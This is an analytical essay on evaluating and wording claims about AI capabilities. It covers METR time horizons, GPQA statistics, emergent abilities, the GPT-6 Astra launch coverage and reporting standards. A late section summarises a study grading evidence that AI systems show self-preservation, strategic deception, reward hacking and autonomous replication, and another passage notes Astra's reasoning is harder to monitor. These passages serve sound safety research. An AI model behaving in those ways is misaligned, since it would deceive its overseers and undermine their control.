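Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

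The hours measure how long a person takes to do the task, and the model may finish in a fraction of that time. They also depend on how well the person knows the work. A contractor who has never seen a piece of software may need a day for a repair that its maintainer makes in an hour, so a horizon based on contractors' times will be longer than one based on the maintainer's.

### Which tasks the time horizon covers

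Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart as a sign that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Critics object that the tasks can't support this. They are mostly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, which are the easiest kind for developers to train models on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

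METR's choice of tasks fits its purpose of learning how far models could speed up AI research, because much of that research is programming. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that one of the original authors has also defended the central findings against criticism of the method. But METR has mainly responded by changing the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) later acknowledged that most of the original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less.

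The November update added work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap can narrow. For now, METR's own results support the critics' doubts about breadth. A 27-hour horizon can be used to predict how a model will do on well-specified software work, but it is of little use for predicting how the model will do on a 27-hour task in planning or design.

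Within software, the published horizon has sometimes been too low, and it would have misled a forecaster who treated it as a ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, looks at 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The post also reports that agents have built imperfect web browsers and compilers from precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

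*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that extending the measure with 50 tasks of 32 hours each, every one attempted by two people, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will pass 32 hours within weeks of the November figures.

Hours are still a better unit than an index with no natural zero. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is, because a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Hours at least mean something outside the test. But an employer can't treat a model with a 20-hour horizon as twice as capable as one with a 10-hour horizon. If nearly all of a firm's tasks take under an hour, the longer horizon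 will hardly change its results, while a firm whose tasks take 15 hours could see a large difference.

### What a checked proof can establish

Some achievements can be judged without a benchmark. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked it, so its correctness doesn't depend on a grader, an answer key or a comparison group. Contamination isn't a concern either, because no published solution existed for a model to memorize.

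A success like this proves that AI systems can do original mathematics at the highest level. Anyone who had inferred otherwise from low benchmark scores was wrong, and later failures will not change that. Evaluators should give such a success more weight than a score of 95% on any set of problems with known answers.

The result doesn't settle how reliable the ability is. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or roughly a century of running time in total. If each agent had worked alone with a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof, there would have been an 86% chance that at least one succeeded. Such a low success rate is tolerable in mathematics because software can pick out the correct proof. A hospital or a law firm has no such software, and would have to pay someone to read through all 10,000 answers.

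Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't show where the idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much of the achievement can be credited to the model, not whether the proof is correct.

One proof also doesn't establish how broad the ability is. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this is evidence of skill at putting a very long argument into a form that software can verify, not of discovery. Both results come from a subject with exact rules and instant feedback, where developers can train models on millions of checked attempts. They are compatible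 with the fact that the same companies' models misread their own failed experiments at Epoch.

Developers can make an achievement more informative by publishing the failures with it. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, recounts OpenAI's report that laboratories made 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 and that 35 of them attached to their targets. The 35 successes show that the model can do this, and knowing the total lets a biologist estimate that about one design in nine will work on similar targets and decide how many to order.

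## Wording the claim and auditing it

A model answers most questions on a science test correctly. Its developer announces that it is good at scientific reasoning, a newspaper reports that it reasons like a scientist, and an investor concludes that it will soon replace scientists. Each claim is stronger than the last, although nobody has collected new evidence.

### How a score becomes a forecast

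Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, set out a way to check such a chain. They begin with what the claim is about. It may be a criterion, meaning something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. Or it may be a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the tester measured that same thing or something else. The wider the gap, the more evidence the claim needs. This table applies their scheme to a high score on a science test:

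| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can answer questions like these | The items cover the subject (content validity), and the score holds up in other formats and settings (external validity) |
| It will do well on a PhD qualifying exam | Also, scores on the test predict scores on such exams (criterion validity) |
| It can reason scientifically | Also, the test covers the parts of reasoning, agrees with other tests of reasoning, and can be told apart from tests of memory (construct validity) |
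| It can do a scientist's job | Scores predict results in that job, and decisions based on them turn out as intended (criterion and consequential validity) |

Consequential validity is about what happens when people act on a score. If a laboratory replaces its chemists with a model because it scored well on a multiple-choice test, and the experiments then go wrong, the score was a bad basis for that decision even if it was accurate.

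A tester can forecast a model's performance without attributing a trait to it. For example, if scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, the tester can use the olympiad scores to forecast the algebra scores without deciding whether either test measures reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues also defend imperfect tests, because a score that can't support a claim of "expert-level reasoning" may still support one about textbook problems. Their framework gives less guidance on how much evidence is enough. Auditors rate each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and two careful auditors could disagree. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest requiring more evidence when the possible harm is greater, so that a claim about medical triage needs independent replication but a claim about puzzle games does not.

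### Auditing a "PhD-level" model

Suppose a model scores 90% on GPQA Diamond and its developer says it reasons "at PhD level". GPQA Diamond contains 198 of the 448 GPQA questions, chosen because expert checkers could answer them and most skilled non-experts could not, even with web access.

The standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 198), or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%. This interval estimates the model's accuracy on new questions that people wrote and filtered in the same way. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call this accuracy generalized accuracy and distinguish it from benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test.

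The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy is whether the model would give the same answers again. Suppose a model always gets 170 questions right, always gets 12 wrong, and gets the other 16 right half the time. Its score will vary by about 2 points either way from run to run. One model can therefore reliably outscore another on these 198 questions even when there is only weak evidence that it is better at such questions in general. *New Report*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST of a study it published, shows this for some pairs of models on GPQA Diamond.

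The auditor should next list what the items cover:

- They comprise 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and only 19 in biology. On 19 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of more than 13 points either way.
- Each has four options. Corrected for guessing, 90% becomes 87%.
- Each contains everything needed to answer it. None asks the model to choose a research problem, run an experiment or notice that one has failed.

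The phrase "PhD level" could describe the questions or the people. It describes the questions only loosely, because their writers labelled some of them as hard undergraduate material. NIST also reports that these labels had little relation to which questions were difficult for 22 leading models, so a question that requires a doctorate for a person may be easy for a model, and an undergraduate question may be hard.

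The phrase has some support as a comparison with people. In 2024 OpenAI asked experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions. They got about 70% right, and OpenAI's o1 model did better. OpenAI added that this didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in every respect, only better at some problems that a PhD holder should be able to solve. That qualification is worth copying, but people who repeat the claim tend to leave it out.

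Results on other tests can show whether the score tracks a general ability. In the launch table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives GPQA Diamond scores for six models, all between 92.6% and 96.0%, a gap of fewer than seven questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second with 95.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, Gemini scores 19.1% and Claude scores 52.6%. A GPQA score near the top is therefore a poor guide to other demanding work. The mismatch doesn't show that Gemini reasons badly about science, because command-line work requires more than reasoning.

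The developer could defend any of these three claims, given the right evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model answered 178 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly in one run." | The record of answers, with the prompt and harness |
| "It can answer roughly 86% to 94% of new multiple-choice science questions of this kind." | Also a similar score on newly written questions, to rule out contamination |
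| "It answers hard questions in physics and chemistry more accurately than people with PhDs in those subjects." | Also a lead over a fair sample of such people on the same questions, including some without options |

The strongest version leaves out biology because its 19 questions are too few. None of the three versions includes the claim that the model reasons at PhD level, which would require evidence about the rest of what a PhD involves. But calling the score "just guessing" would be much further from the truth, since guessing would get about 50 questions right.

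### "Sparks" of general intelligence

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study, tested GPT-4 on particular tasks and named a general trait in its title. The researchers had early access to the model and gave it problems it was unlikely to have met, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams, or proving in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes. They concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence.

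Critics objected mainly to the evidence. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that outsiders could not inspect the training data, so they could not tell how new the problems were. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the *New York Times* that companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. The researchers had described their own approach as subjective and informal. They chose the examples, and a handful of impressive conversations can't show how often a model would do as well on problems somebody else picked.

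The examples did establish the narrower but still important point that one model, without special training for each job, could produce useful work in mathematics, programming, law and medicine. The researchers also reported failures at planning and arithmetic, which the title doesn't mention. Later models have gone far beyond what GPT-4 could do, so the study was right about the direction of progress. But its examples didn't measure general intelligence, and they were too weak to support its conclusion, even if that conclusion turns out to be nearly right.

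### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

A claim can also overstate how suddenly an ability appeared. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed "emergent abilities", which they defined as those that small language models lack and larger ones have. In their charts, scores on tasks such as arithmetic stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. Many readers took this to mean that dangerous skills might appear without warning.

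Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to the scoring rule. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit is p, its chance of a point is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
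| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on individual digits improves steadily, while the score for whole answers looks flat and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-bench occurred under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

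Wei replied that people want the whole answer, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless. Du and colleagues (2024) later found tasks where models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain point, even under smoother metrics. So the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues had not claimed that it did.

Both kinds of score matter for safety. If a cyberattack works only when all ten steps succeed, attackers will go from almost no successes to many over a short period. An evaluator who tracks the individual steps can anticipate this. It would then be accurate to say that attacks suddenly started to succeed, but misleading to say that the model suddenly learned to carry them out.

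### What OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 led to headlines about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). On its launch page, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but doesn't call it AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, makes the same distinction. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the statements about AGI at a press briefing.

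Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model", as *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that he left readers to decide for themselves and added, "I think we're there."

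Most of these are personal opinions that Brockman hedged, but he didn't hedge the closing line, which made it easy to quote alone. Journalists left out the hedges and put that line in headlines, one of which attributed it to the company. Latent Space, a newsletter whose writers had tested Astra before its release, shortened the whole exchange to "Greg says AGI is here".

The reports also disagree about what AGI means to OpenAI. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Forlini's version, a system must do *all* such work at least as well as people, and in Constantin's, it must be generally smarter than humans. A model that outperformed people at 60% of valuable work would meet the charter's definition but not Forlini's.

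The launch table isn't enough to settle the matter, even under the charter's definition. Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench and 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks, but the table gives no scores for people, so we can't tell whether Astra outperforms them. ARC-AGI-3 has a human comparison, but playing its games isn't economically valuable work.

"Most aligned" is also a claim about a general trait. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of unsafe computer use, Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that Astra misbehaved least among the models tested on that benchmark. According to the same page, Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which matters for checking whether good behaviour in tests continues in use.

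Misreporting a result can do as much damage as making a bold claim. Forlini reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on a different test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A security team that relied on the article would think Astra had a perfect score on a test it failed more than half the time.

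### Claims that are too weak

Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, warned in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021) that his colleagues were overcorrecting for hype. He called the problem underclaiming. His main example was a 2017 study in which adding one misleading sentence to a passage made reading-comprehension systems fail. Later papers cited this failure as a fact about language systems in general, without mentioning that newer systems coped much better. Bowman argued that such citations damaged researchers' credibility and left the public unprepared for the harm that more capable systems could do.

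Some sceptical forecasts failed quickly. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it. Within about a year, GPT-3.5 could answer questions about such situations. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had given ChatGPT a D on one of his exams, bet that no AI would earn A's on most of them before 2029. Less than three months later, GPT-4 got an A on one of them.

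LeCun inferred a permanent limit from a theory about what text contains, and Caplan treated one model's grade as a guide to the next six years. "Language models cannot reason" is as general a claim as "language models can reason" and needs at least as much evidence. The Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* made the same error when it generalized from failures on four puzzles to "fundamental barriers". A writer can avoid this by giving the model and the date, as in "GPT-3.5 failed these four stories in early 2023", which will stay true however good later models become.

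### Grading the evidence on loss of control

In AI safety, people often have to make claims before they can observe the outcome. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, adapted Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to this problem. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard for its developers to control. Three of them rated each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. Some studies bear on several properties, so there are 25 sets of grades:

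| | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

They then combined the grades with the direction of the findings to reach a verdict on each property:

- Weakly plausible: agency, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward that guides training) and goal misgeneralization (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training).
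- Speculative: autonomous replication, where one study pointed each way.
- Weakly implausible: situational awareness, or a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" for evidence that points towards a property but has serious limitations, and they stress that it isn't a probability. "Studies prove that AI is escaping human control" overstates the result, because no study earned a reasonable grade for external validity. But 16 of the 25 assessments gave weak support for a property and only five counted against one, so "there is no evidence" understates it.

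The verdicts also depend on the grading rules. One insufficient grade makes a study "speculative", so a positive result from an artificial setting can get the same label as no result. Stricter grading changes the verdict on situational awareness to highly implausible, and more generous grading could change it to weakly plausible. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so anyone who cited the negative verdict as a fact about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would repeat the mistake Bowman described.

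Strong external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties. Responsible researchers won't release a model onto the open internet to see whether it copies itself. If regulators waited for such realistic evidence, they might get it only from an accident. Uuk and colleagues therefore recommend more and better testing, rather than dismissal or alarm.

This is consistent with Salaudeen and colleagues' advice to demand more evidence when the stakes are high, once the claim is specified. The claim "This model is safe to use in triage" needs strong evidence because people will get hurt if it is wrong. Much less evidence is enough for "This danger is worth investigating", since a mistake would only waste some research.

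### Who gains from strong claims

Companies control much of the testing they profit from, as Grill argued, and Branford and Kraft give two examples. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise o3 in December 2024. The two organizations kept the funding secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. LeCun later said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

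These are good reasons to distrust a particular score until someone independent reproduces it. Branford and Kraft go further and suggest that many prominent benchmarks do little except mislead the public and exclude outsiders. That claim is too strong for mathematics, where models have since proved results that experts could check line by line.

Smaller favours can also affect what gets reported. After heavy use, Latent Space called Astra a "fully capable" AI engineer, and said it wrote about Astra because OpenAI had been the most generous with trial limits. The testers thought other leading models would probably work similarly, but a reader of this review alone might conclude that Astra was unique. Sceptics have incentives too, since a paper about a spectacular failure attracts attention.

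### Reporting standards

Official guidance has grown quickly, though most of it is voluntary and much of it is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws NIST's attention to its researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents, which a single accuracy figure can hide.

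ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, from August, that helps organizations build tests around their own objectives instead of using one test for everything. In November, NIST opened comments on a draft about uplift, or how much a system's help increases what people can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen.

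This guidance covers running a test more fully than wording the conclusion. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (July 2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. In the review of 445 benchmarks, only about half of the papers offered any evidence of validity.

Standards bodies can also introduce strong claims through their vocabulary. "SI" in the title of the November draft stands for "super intelligence", and NIST (2026) uses the same term in a bulletin to describe the systems covered by its new report on attacks against machine learning. The bulletin cites no test showing that these systems are superintelligent, so its use of the term is not evidence that they are.

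### A checklist for claims

Before publishing or repeating a claim about a model's abilities, a writer can check the following:

1. Does the claim give the model, version, date, harness and number of items, with a margin of error?
2. Is it about these items, similar items, a different task or a general skill, and is there evidence for each step beyond the items?
3. If it mentions people, which people were they, and did they answer the same questions under the same conditions?
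4. If it says that a model *cannot* do something, have the testers ruled out a bad prompt, missing tools and a faulty item, and does the claim name the models they tested?
5. If it quotes somebody, are the hedges still there, and was the speaker giving a personal opinion or the company's position?
6. Who paid for the test, who could see the items beforehand, and has anyone independent repeated it?
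7. What result would make the writer withdraw the claim?
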